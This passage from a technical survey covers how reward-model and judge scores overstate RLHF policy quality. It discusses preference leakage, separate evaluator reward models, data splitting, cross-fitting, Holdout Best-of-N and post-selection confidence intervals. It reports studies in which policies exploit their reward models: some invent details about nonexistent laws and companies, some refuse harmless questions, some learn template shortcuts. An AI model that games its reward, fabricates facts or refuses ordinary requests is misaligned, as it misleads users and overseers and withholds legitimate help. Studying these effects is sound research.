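ArmoRM and AlpacaEval 2 also ranked QRPO and SimPO differently in one comparison. With a Llama model trained on the UltraFeedback prompts, ArmoRM's raw score put SimPO ahead, 0.1539 to 0.1504. In AlpacaEval 2, QRPO won 65.6% of its comparisons and SimPO 39.2%. Adjusting for length narrowed the win rates to 49.8% and 47.0%, so length accounted for much of the difference. ArmoRM's length-adjusted score also favoured QRPO. But with a Mistral model on another dataset, the two measures disagreed even after adjusting for length. ArmoRM narrowly ranked DPO first of the four methods, and AlpacaEval 2 ranked it third. The two measures used different questions, so the scoring model may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

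A reversal shows that at least one scoring model has the order wrong, but not which one. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the stronger judge could not make its score fall while the training judge's score rises, but they acknowledge that an error that changes with the policy could. They therefore also examined which criteria the training judge credited too generously, and found signs that the policy had learned template-like shortcuts.

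### Preference leakage

A judge can favour a policy that it has never scored. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a common way of building models, in which a large language model writes example answers, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate them, and a language model judges the student. The paper defines preference leakage as inflated scores caused by the judge being related to the model that wrote the examples.

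The model that writes a response and the model that judges it can be related in three ways. They may be the same model. Developers may have fine-tuned one from the other or trained one on the other's outputs. Or the two may belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, which usually have similar designs and overlapping pretraining data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction tuning because the instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from another model's answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

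Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score for models $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right), \qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}.$$

Each term measures how far the win rate a student gets from its own teacher exceeds its average win rate across the two judges. If each student gets 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the other judge, the score is 20%. The score measures disagreement between the judges, so it can't show which is closer to human opinion.

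For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero with both students (−0.1% and 1.7%). Every large score involved Gemini, and three writers are too few to tell how general the effect is.

The researchers then varied the relation between writer and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

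| Relation between writer and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Writer learned from the judge's answers, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Writer learned from the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

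The most surprising results are in the inheritance rows, where the student learned from another small model that had learned from the judge. The bias was almost as large as when the judge wrote the examples, and changing the prompts did not reduce it.

The bias rose with the share of training examples that came from the related model, and no share was small enough to be clearly safe. The smallest student models showed the most bias. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

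It is also hard to detect. When asked to recognize their own students' answers, the judges were right 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet a small text classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up recognizable habits that affected the judges' verdicts, even though the judges could not identify them. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove the students' style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

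Correcting the judge was harder. On comparisons that people had also labelled, GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students more often than their opponents, by 17.8 points. Changing the prompt did not reduce this gap (18.3 points), and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6. Only a calibration that estimated the bias on a separate held-out set reduced it substantially, to 7.3.

Evidence from public leaderboards is more limited. Vicuna is related to GPT-4 through its training data. Three sizes of the model ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote.

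Preference leakage differs from reusing a reward model because the student only imitates training examples, and nobody selects or rewards responses by the judge's score. In the earlier covariance formula, fine-tuning makes responses in the writer's style more common, so the optimism gap is positive if a related judge overrates that style. The study therefore shows that a developer can use new prompts and a judge that didn't score the training data, and still get an inflated result. To rule this out, the developer has to know which model wrote the training examples, and often where that model's own training examples came from.

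One of the study's comparisons comes close to reuse. The researchers had each large model choose the better of two responses, trained a student on those choices with DPO, and then had the same models judge the students. The score was only 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. This was a single round of training on fixed pairs, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, where the policy can find responses the judge overrates.

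Belonging to the same model family may alone be enough for a reward model to favor a policy by a constant amount. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models from several families on the same data and compared how they scored policies from their own and other families. Reward models scored policies from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than gold reward justified. This bonus was present before any optimization, and neither best-of-256 nor reinforcement learning increased it. A constant bonus doesn't add to the optimism gap, though it can distort comparisons between policies from different families. Preference leakage does add to the gap, because it arises during fine-tuning.

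Malik and colleagues advise training with a reward model from the policy's own lineage, so a reward model reused for evaluation is likely to be related to the policy it scores. *CoEval* (2026) avoids such relations by dropping any judge from the same vendor as the model under test. In its data, this changed no ranking and moved no model's score by more than 0.016, so a mixed panel may already dilute judges' bias toward their own family. That bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's answers when they really are better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work.

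### Keeping the measuring model out of the reward

Many recent experiments reserve at least one scoring model for evaluation. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* excludes its ground-truth reward model from the set used for training and rechecks the results using win rates from a GPT judge. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) trains ranking models on one judge's labels and tests them with another judge. Under the second judge, a small model trained to imitate a larger one scored 0.771 on a standard measure of ranking quality, while the larger model scored 0.577. The paper suggests that the larger model had learned quirks of the first judge that the second did not share.

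When a task has an answer key, developers can check the reward against it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's reward with the answer key on all 25,600 responses from each training run. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them did not grow. Scoring a policy with its own training reward can therefore avoid overstating its accuracy, but confirming this required an independent answer key.

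Without an answer key, experimenters have to justify their gold model. Wang, Du and colleagues averaged the scores of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, and checked them on 444 pairs of responses. The two models agreed on 91.4% of pairs, while judges from two other families agreed with the averaged score on 85% to 87%. The Skywork models might agree more often because they share some errors.

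By this gold standard, reinforcement learning raised proxy reward steadily while gold reward levelled off. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. The policies also learned a different bad habit from each reward model. Those trained against the Qwen reward model made up details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% to 95% before training. Those trained against the Llama reward model made up details much less often, but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Each reward model rewarded the habit its policies learned, so its scores could not have exposed the problem.

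*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), by a related team, used the same gold models to study what happens when developers edit a reward model. The team made eight versions of a reward model that raised or lowered the reward for headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, plus a control version that left these rewards unchanged. They continued training six policies against each of the nine versions, for 54 runs in all. They also scored every response with the original reward model and the two gold models, but none of these scores counted toward the reward. The original model was not a fully independent measure, since the six policies had been trained against it up to that point, but it scored every run on the same scale.

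Before training, the researchers forecast each behaviour from its covariance with the change in score among responses to the same prompt. For the six edits that did not make answers run to the length limit, the forecasts explained 82% of the changes in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps. The researchers also used this method to rank the edits by how much each would increase the gap between the original model's score and gold reward. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.94 over steps 20 to 30, but the actual ranking had largely reversed by steps 160 to 200, when the correlation was −0.77.

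Nearly all of the late change was in gold reward. The original reward model's average score moved by no more than 0.02 standard deviations under any edit, so a team relying on it would have seen almost no difference between the edits. A team with gold scores would also have chosen badly if it had stopped after 30 steps. The reversal did not occur when the researchers replaced the reward model with three others trained on more data. These three kept the same order throughout, and all of them raised gold reward early in training.

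## Splitting the preference data between separate reward models

A developer can get a second reward model without collecting new labels by dividing the existing comparisons and training one model on each part. Because the models learn from different comparisons, their estimation errors differ. Both will still learn any systematic error present throughout the dataset, such as a preference among all the raters for confident answers.

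### How to divide the comparisons

The developer should split the data by prompt, keeping all comparisons for a prompt in the same part. Preference datasets often contain several comparisons per prompt, and dividing these at random would let both models learn from the same responses, including any that a rater misjudged. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting policies that exploit their reward, groups examples by a hash of the prompt (a short code that is the same for identical text).

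A hash misses prompts that differ by a word or a comma, so the developer should also look for near-duplicates. *BiasReducer* keeps its preference data separate from its test benchmarks by dropping any example whose prompt matches a test prompt after normalization or shares 13 consecutive words with one. This reduced the dataset from 77,004 examples to 66,850. The same search can find near-duplicates between two parts of a preference dataset.

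The developer then trains one reward model on each part and uses each for a different purpose. Choices about a model's training, such as when to stop, should depend only on that model's part of the data, since tuning model A on model B's comparisons would make their errors related again. The test prompts should be new to the policy and to every reward model. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* took its extra training pairs from prompts already in the reward models' training data, so its test prompts remained new to every reward model.

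### Two parts or three

In the running example, the best of 16 responses scores 2.50 on average, of which 1.25 is true reward and 1.25 is error. A second, equally accurate reward model whose errors are independent of the first model's would score the same winner at 1.25 on average, which is the winner's true reward. The second model's errors did not affect which response won, so they are uncorrelated with the selection, however hard the developer optimizes against the first model.

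The second score is right only if the second model's errors average zero for good and bad responses alike. Preference training tends to shrink scores towards the average, which affects the two scores differently. If both models halve their scores, which is the ideal correction in this example, the first model scores its own winner correctly at 1.25, but the second scores it too low, at 0.62. A gap between the two scores is therefore a sign that the first model's errors affected the selection, but the gap can be larger than any overestimate in the first score.

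If the preference data is split into two parts, the developer must decide which jobs to separate. The table uses the earlier example, in which data selection and reinforcement learning each reweight responses with strength 1. It assumes that models A, B and C are equally accurate and have independent errors.

| Selects data | Optimizes | Evaluates | Rise in reported score | Rise in true reward | KL from starting policy |
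|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A | A | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A | B | B | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A | B | C | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Keeping B for evaluation corrects the reported score, but the policy still exploits A's errors in both data selection and optimization. Using B for optimization instead spreads the exploitation over two sets of errors, but then neither model can give an unbiased score. Only the three-way split both spreads the exploitation and leaves a model, C, that can give an unbiased score. If C is also used to choose a checkpoint, its score for that checkpoint will again be somewhat too high.

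### Cross-fitting

In a single split, each part of the preference data is used for only one purpose. Cross-fitting rotates these roles and averages the results. With two parts, the developer trains reward model A on one and reward model B on the other. The developer then trains one policy against A and scores it with B, and trains another against B and scores it with A. With three parts, the developer runs three rotations, so that each part is used once for data selection, once for optimization and once for evaluation.

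Each rotation needs its own policy, because a policy shaped by both A and B depends on the errors of both, and reassigning their jobs afterwards cannot undo that. The cross-fitted average therefore describes the training procedure rather than any one policy. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) explains that ordinary cross-validation has the same property, since it estimates the average performance of several models trained on different parts of the data. The paper also finds that this average is still informative about a particular model, so it can be some guide to the policy a developer releases.

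The developer shouldn't release whichever policy scored higher and report that score, because picking the higher score is another selection. Retraining on all the comparisons will usually produce a better policy than the average suggests, since the reward model has more data. But it leaves no comparisons for an independent evaluator.

Training the extra policies takes most of the compute. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, policy training took about 2,950 GPU-hours, while scoring, sampling and reward-model training together took under 100. Rotation takes much less compute when there is no policy to train. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* redrew its split of the comparisons 50 times, which was practical because it trained only a final scoring layer on top of a frozen network and used best-of-8 instead of reinforcement learning.

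Cross-fitting can also produce training labels for a single policy. *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that learn from their own successful and failed attempts. The recorded attempts are split into two halves, and each half is used to train a critic, a network that predicts how well an attempt will go. Each critic then rates only attempts from the other half. For each task, the top 30% of action sequences get a positive label and the rest a negative one, and one policy learns from all of them. This keeps a critic from rating an action highly just because it memorized how that attempt ended. But Zhao and colleagues note that it does not prevent "bias or poor support", meaning too few examples of some situations. Both critics also influence the final policy, so neither could evaluate it independently. The researchers instead counted how often the robot succeeded.

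### The 2022 experiment

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied how far a policy exploits its reward model. Asking people to compare versions of the policy from different points in training would have been a more direct test, but the researchers noted that new human feedback can be "slow and expensive". They instead split their existing comparisons in half and trained a "train" reward model on one half and a "test" reward model on the other. They then optimized policies against the train model with PPO and used the test model only for scoring.

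They did this at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes scored every policy, giving 49 combinations in each set. To make the scores comparable, the researchers subtracted each reward model's average score on a held-out set of several thousand samples.

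In every case, the train and test scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. In the main comparison, the divergence began after about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues concluded that reward models become easier to exploit at higher scores, and that larger ones are more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually did poorly according to the largest test model. Small policies also did poorly because 52-billion-parameter models had written almost all the responses in the preference data, so the reward models had been trained on little text like the small policies' output. Comparing the same policy size across the two sets of runs helps separate this problem from the effect of reward-model size.

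The researchers called these experiments "not conclusive" because the train and test models might fail in the same ways. The split also covered only the last of three training stages. Every reward model had already been pretrained as a language model and then trained on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, so errors from those stages could affect both scores. The late divergence between the scores is good evidence that the policies exploited errors specific to one half of the data. The early agreement is much weaker evidence that the scores were right, since an error common to both halves would raise both.

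The policies in this experiment could also write at most 32 tokens per response, or roughly two dozen words. That leaves little room for long answers, elaborate formatting or invented detail, so the point at which the scores diverged may not generalize to current policies.

### Later versions of the test

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with best-of-$N$ sampling. They trained two reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used one to pick the best of $N$ responses, with $N$ up to 256, to each of 100 held-out prompts. They then compared the two models' scores for the chosen responses. With conventional reward models of 3 billion parameters, the gap between the two scores widened as $N$ grew.

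The researchers then tried a simpler kind of reward model. A language model rates each response on 13 features, such as factuality and readability, and training only determines how much weight each feature gets. The two scores stayed much closer together, probably because a particular sample of comparisons can only slightly distort a model with 14 adjustable numbers. Swapping the models' roles didn't change the results. But both models used feature ratings from the same language model, so a mistake in those ratings would raise both scores and leave the gap small. When Go and colleagues compared the feature-based models with a gold reward model instead, the gap was again smaller than for conventional models, though it still grew with $N$.

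The result depends on the data as well as the type of reward model. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 50 features that a language model had proposed. They found a gap only at high $N$ on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, but a clear gap from about four responses on SHP, a dataset of answers from online forums. A split that reveals little on one dataset may therefore reveal more on another.

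Some recent papers evaluate with separately built scorers instead of dividing one dataset. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a text-recognition program as the training reward for image generation and reserves other scorers for testing. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains policies to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, then scores them with reward models not used in training. On HH-RLHF, some policies learned to refuse harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model rewarded these refusals, but the held-out one penalized them.

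Splitting HH-RLHF might not have revealed this problem, because both halves would have contained few examples of a good answer to a sensitive question. Bai and colleagues had seen overcautious policies themselves and blamed the way they collected the data. They had asked raters to pick the more harmful response, which produced few such examples.

Two reward models can also filter each other's training data without a split. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trains two models on the same dataset, and in each batch each model selects the pairs that the other will learn from. This is meant to exclude mislabelled pairs, since a model tends to assign low probability to their labels. With 40% of the labels deliberately reversed, a reward model trained this way scored 74.4% on a standard benchmark, compared with 71.5% for a model trained without filtering and 67.6% for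 one that selected its own pairs. Self-selection thus reinforced the model's mistakes. Even with two models, each one's errors affect what the other learns, so one would not give an independent score for a policy trained against the other.

### Holdout Best-of-N

Splitting the comparisons addresses estimation error, and a similar method addresses the scoring noise of a judge that samples its verdicts. Shah and Li consider a developer who already has several scores for every response and wants to estimate the judge's long-run average score for the best-of-N winner. Their method, Holdout Best-of-N, chooses the winner using all but one of each response's scores, evaluates it with its remaining score, and repeats this until every score has been held out once.

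Suppose a judge scores response A at 9, 5 and 4 and response B at 6, 6 and 5.

| Scores used to choose | A's average | B's average | Winner | Winner's held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7.0 | 6.0 | A | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | B | 6 |
| 3 and 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 | A | 5 |

The Holdout estimate is the average of the last column, which is 5. Choosing by all three scores and reporting the winner's average would give 6. In general, let $R_{m,k}$ be the $k$-th of $K$ scores for response $m$, and let $W_k$ be the response with the highest average when score $k$ is left out. The estimate is then

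$$\hat\Theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_{W_k,\,k}.$$

If the developer has more than $N$ responses, the method also averages over every group of $N$. Sorting the responses makes this fast, because a response's overall rank determines how many groups it ranks first in.

This estimate is unbiased. Once the other scores have determined a winner, the held-out score is a fresh draw for that response, so its expected value is the judge's true average for it. This holds for every row of the table, and averaging the rows introduces no bias even though they are not independent of one another.

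With three scores per response, the estimate is for choosing by two of them, a slightly different selection rule from the one the developer might expect. Choosing by all three could give a better or worse result, since using more scores is not always better. In an example from Shah and Li, two responses have true averages of 0 and 0.5, and the noise in each score is +1 or −1. Choosing by one score gives an expected value of 0.375, and choosing by the average of two gives 0.344.

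Shah and Li prove that no method can avoid this limitation. With $K$ independent scores per response and nothing else known about the judge, a rule that selects with $J$ scores has an exactly unbiased estimate only if $J < K$. The proof uses two responses that the judge passes or fails at random. The expected value of anything calculated from $K$ scores is a polynomial of degree at most $K$ in each response's pass rate. The expected result of selecting with $J$ scores has degree $J+1$, because evaluating the winner takes one more score than choosing it. The two can therefore match only if $J+1 \le K$, so a developer who selects with all $K$ scores needs one fresh score of the winner for an unbiased estimate.

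Removing the bias can make the estimate less precise. The $K$ held-out results tend to err in the same direction, because each score left out of one round helps choose the winner in the others. Suppose two responses are equally good and their scores have normal noise with a variance of 1. With 16 scores each, Shah and Li's formulas give a mean squared error of about 0.118 for Holdout, compared with 0.063 for reporting the higher average, which is biased slightly upward but varies less. With 100 scores each, the errors are about 0.032 and 0.010.

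The comparison is very different when selection uses only one noisy score. In a simulation with eight responses and eight scores each, the typical error was 0.83 when the same score chose the winner and was reported for it, 0.27 when the first score chose the winner and the other seven evaluated it, and 0.14 when the scores rotated between these roles. Rotation needed all 64 scores, while the fixed split needed only 15 because only the winner received extra scores. With the same total number of scores spread over many prompts, the fixed split was slightly more precise.

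### When repeated scores are not independent

Holdout fails if a judge's scores for the same response share an error. This could happen if the developer collects the scores in one session, or if the judge's behaviour changes over time. The held-out score then includes some of the same error that helped the response win. Shah and Li simulated this with eight scores per response, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, and groups of four responses.

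| Correlation between scores | Share of the winner's luck that reappears | Bias in evaluating the winner | Bias from a different choice of winner | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 0.055 | −0.016 | 0.039 |
| 0.4 | 82% | 0.183 | −0.048 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 97% | 0.307 | −0.072 | 0.236 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect, because selection averages seven scores. Averaging removes most of the independent noise but none of the shared error, so a large part of what remains will reappear in the eighth score. The negative column arises because averaging removes less error when scores are correlated, so the rule picks slightly worse winners than it would with independent scores. If the judge is instead harsher on every response in one round of scoring, only the overall level of the scores changes.

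All of these experiments use synthetic scores, so it is unknown how well any real judge satisfies the assumptions. Shah and Li suggest randomizing the order of calls and using separate sessions to look for dependence, but these checks can't rule it out. The method also estimates only the judge's own average opinion, and it doesn't help with a single deterministic reward model.

The same rotation could work with deterministic reward models if each column of scores came from a model trained on a different part of the preference data. The proof would still hold, because it only requires the held-out column to be independent of the columns used to choose the winner. The developer could then cross-fit best-of-N without training extra policies. But one model's errors may be similar across many prompts, so adding prompts would make this estimate more precise only up to a point.

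### What splitting costs

The obvious drawback is that each reward model learns from less data. The next table shows a bad case for the running example, in which all the error is estimation error and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons.

| Data per reward model | SD of error | Winner's score from the selecting model | Winner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
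| Half | 1.41 | 3.06 | 1.02 |
| One third | 1.73 | 3.53 | 0.88 |

An independent model would score each winner correctly on average, but splitting the data makes the winner itself worse. A two-way split lowers its true reward by 0.23 points, and a three-way split lowers it by 0.37.

The loss is probably much smaller with a large dataset. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for how accuracy on helpfulness comparisons depends on the sizes of the reward model and the dataset. By this formula, halving the data lowers accuracy by between half a percentage point and one point, depending on the base of the logarithm they used. Under the normal model, if accuracy starts at 75%, the winner's true reward then falls from 1.25 to between 1.21 and 1.23.

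However, if halving the data barely reduces a reward model's accuracy, then estimation error is only a small part of its total error on ordinary responses, and an evaluator trained on the other half will remove only a small part of the optimism gap. Splitting helps most where estimation error is large, which is also where it reduces accuracy most. The unusual responses that optimization produces may be an exception. Models trained on the two halves can agree on ordinary text and still make different errors on these responses, as the late divergence in the 2022 experiment suggests.

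With smaller datasets, the loss of training data is harder to dismiss. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) trained policies on different shares of about 27,000 preference pairs and found that helpfulness fell as the share decreased. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) divides several public datasets in half for a different purpose, which leaves 26,874 training comparisons from UltraFeedback and 8,854 from HelpSteer3. A three-way split of HelpSteer3 would leave about 5,900 for each model. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, but their labels came from a perfectly consistent gold model. Human labels are noisier, so the minimum is likely to be higher.

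Splitting also makes the evaluation less certain. The evaluator's score is right on average over the datasets that might have trained it, but the developer has only one of those datasets. If it makes the evaluator overrate bullet points, testing on more prompts won't help, but training the evaluator on more comparisons or averaging over several evaluators will. An evaluator's independent errors make the reported score less precise without biasing it, so the split need not be equal, and a developer who cares most about the policy might give 80% of the comparisons to the training reward model.

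The alternative is to train on all the existing comparisons and pay for new human judgements of the final policy. An equal split of HelpSteer3 sets aside 8,854 comparisons, but a thousand new ones between the final and starting policies would estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. The new comparisons would also use the policy's own responses, while an evaluator trained on old comparisons has to extrapolate to them.

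But people have to judge each new policy, while a reward model can score hundreds of checkpoints at little extra cost. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) used human preferences to judge policies trained with different reward models, but included only nine because the process was "exceedingly expensive". A split is therefore better for monitoring a training run, while new human labels are better for evaluating the one or two policies a developer might release.

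## Statistical corrections that account for selection

Splitting the data leaves less of it for each task. Post-selection inference, a branch of statistics, lets an analyst use the same data both to choose what to estimate and to estimate it, then corrects the result to account for that choice.

A procedure for computing 95% confidence intervals should capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For a normally distributed score, the ordinary interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It has 95% coverage if the analyst decided what to estimate before seeing the data. Suppose a developer scores twenty equally good checkpoints, each with independent noise, and computes the ordinary interval for the one that scores highest. The interval misses whenever the largest of the twenty errors exceeds 1.96 standard errors, so it captures that checkpoint's true average only $0.975^{20}$,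 or about 60%, of the time.

### Intervals that hold for every selection

One solution is to make the interval wide enough for any choice the analyst could have made. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, developed this for regression, where analysts often try many sets of predictors and report the set that looks best. A predictor's coefficient means something different in each set, so 20 predictors give over 10 million possible coefficients. Let $t_{j\cdot M}$ be the error in the estimated coefficient of predictor $j$ in set $M$, measured in standard errors. The method finds the smallest constant $K$ for which

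$$P\Big(\max_{M}\,\max_{j \in M}\,|t_{j\cdot M}| \le K\Big) \ge 0.95,$$

and reports every coefficient as its estimate plus or minus $K$ standard errors. The proof takes one line. The error in the selected coefficient can't be larger than the largest error among all of them, so an interval that covers the largest error also covers the selected one.

This holds even if the analyst chose informally, changed the rule halfway or picked the most significant result on purpose. It assumes normal errors of equal variance and a separate estimate of that variance, but it doesn't require any of the regression models to be correct. The intervals have to be wider, with $K$ growing at a rate between $\sqrt{\log p}$ and $\sqrt{p}$ for $p$ predictors, depending on how the predictors are related.

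The same argument works for a list of checkpoints. With independent scores, $K$ is 2.24 for two checkpoints and 3.02 for twenty. The interval covers the true value by being wider, but it is still centred on the winner's score, which is as inflated as before.

### Intervals conditional on the selection

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, require the answer to be valid given that the analyst asked the question. If $A$ is the selection event, meaning all the datasets that would have led to the same choice, a 95% interval $C(Y)$ for a quantity $\theta$ must satisfy

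$$P\big(\theta \in C(Y) \mid A\big) \ge 0.95.$$

In one example, scientists measure many quantities, each with a standard error of 1, and test only those that come out above 1 or below −1. When the true value is zero, the usual threshold of 1.96 gives a false positive in 5% of all measurements, but in 16% of the tests the scientists run. Raising the threshold to 2.41 brings this back to 5%. If every research group corrects its own tests this way, the error rate across the field is also 5% in the long run, even without coordination between groups. The corresponding guarantee for intervals that hold for every selection does not extend across groups as easily.

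Sample splitting also meets the condition, but it wastes information by excluding all the data used for selection from the test, which only needs to account for the fact that the selection occurred. Data carving uses the remaining information in those data. In an example from *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024), a researcher takes a second measurement only if the first looks promising. A test on the second measurement alone is valid, but a test that combines both and corrects for the selection detects more real effects at the same error rate.

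### Two checkpoints scored on the same prompts

Suppose a developer scores checkpoints A and B on the same 400 prompts and reports the better one. A's average gain in proxy reward over the starting policy is 0.60 and B's is 0.58. Each estimate has a standard error $s$ of 0.05, and their errors have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 because a prompt that suits one checkpoint tends to suit the other. The ordinary interval for A is 0.50 to 0.70.

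For the conditional interval, we hold fixed the part of B's score that is unrelated to the noise in A's, which is $x_B - \rho x_A$. A would then have won with any score above

$$L = x_B - \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}(x_A - x_B) = 0.58 - 0.02 = 0.56.$$

Given that A won, its score therefore follows a normal distribution with everything below 0.56 cut off. The ends of the interval are the values of $\mu$, A's true average gain, for which

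$$\frac{1-\Phi\big((x_A-\mu)/s\big)}{1-\Phi\big((L-\mu)/s\big)}$$

equals 0.025 and 0.975, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting the ratio to 0.5 gives a corrected estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. Here the interval is 0.36 to 0.70 and the estimate is 0.58. Ignoring the correlation would put the cut-off at B's score of 0.58 and lower the bottom of the interval to 0.13, so the correction depends heavily on how the scores are related.

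In the table, A's score stays at 0.60 while its lead over B varies. The interval valid for every selection is 0.49 to 0.71 in each row.

| A's lead | Ordinary interval | Conditional interval | Hybrid interval | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.45 to 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.48 to 0.70 | 0.60 |
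| 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.60 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction. In a near-tie, the conditional interval becomes so wide that it says very little.

The conditional interval is this wide because its 95% coverage must hold separately for each possible winner. If the two checkpoints, A and B, are equally good, the ordinary interval still covers the winner's true average 95% of the time, although about nine in ten of the misses are overestimates. But if B is truly 0.10 worse than A, it will win about 2% of the time. In those cases, the ordinary interval covers B's true average only about 81% of the time, while the conditional interval covers it 95% of the time.

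### Inference on winners

The hybrid column uses a method by the economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey. According to *Valuing Winners*, they first derived the conditional interval for the best of several options, then found that it can become infinitely long when the leading options are close. Their hybrid method starts with a very conservative interval that covers every candidate at once, with an error rate of 0.5%. It then computes the conditional interval using only values inside the conservative one, and adjusts the error rates to keep the total at 5%. In the example, the resulting interval never extends below 0.45, however close the leading options are.

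*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes another method, the zoom correction, which adapts to the amount of selection bias. It allows any dependence between the candidates, which matters when they answer the same prompts, and does not have to assume that scores are normally distributed. It also works for the top $k$ candidates and those that nearly won, so a developer who keeps several checkpoints could report an interval for each.

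### Splitting the information in one score

Sample splitting divides a dataset between selection and evaluation. Data fission divides each observation instead. If a score $X$ has normal noise with a known variance, the developer can generate a random number $W$ with mean zero and the same variance, then form

$$X^{(1)} = X + W, \qquad X^{(2)} = X - W.$$

The two parts have covariance $\mathrm{Var}(X) - \mathrm{Var}(W) = 0$, and since both are normal, they are independent. The developer selects on the first part and reports the second, which has the right mean but twice the variance. For the two checkpoints, the standard error rises from 0.050 to 0.071, as it would if the developer selected on half of the prompts and evaluated on the other half. The added noise must have the same correlation between A and B as the original noise.

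Data thinning is a closely related method in which the parts add up to the original observation. For example, if the number of mistakes in a response follows a Poisson distribution, assigning each mistake to one of two groups by coin flip produces two independent counts. A single pass-or-fail verdict can't be divided into two independent parts that both carry information.

Fission looks attractive for reward models because, in principle, it needs no second model. In the running example, true reward and error both have a standard deviation of 1. The developer would add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores of 16 responses and pick the response with the highest noisy score. That response's true reward and second score would both average 1.02. Splitting the preference data in half gave the same figures when all the error was estimation error.

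Like shrinkage, this correction requires the developer to know the variance of the reward model's error. If the developer assumes a variance of 0.5 when the true variance is 1, the second score still overstates the winner's quality by 0.56.

### Which error the correction should remove

*Valuing Winners* points out that researchers use "winner's curse" for different quantities, and the best correction depends on which one matters. Suppose A scores 0.60 but its true average is 0.55, while B's true average is 0.57. A's score is then 0.05 too high, and its true average is 0.02 below B's.

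| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Selective winner's curse | Winner's score minus its own true value | 0.05 |
| Global winner's curse | Winner's score minus the true value of the best option | 0.03 |
| Regret | True value of the best option minus that of the winner | 0.02 |

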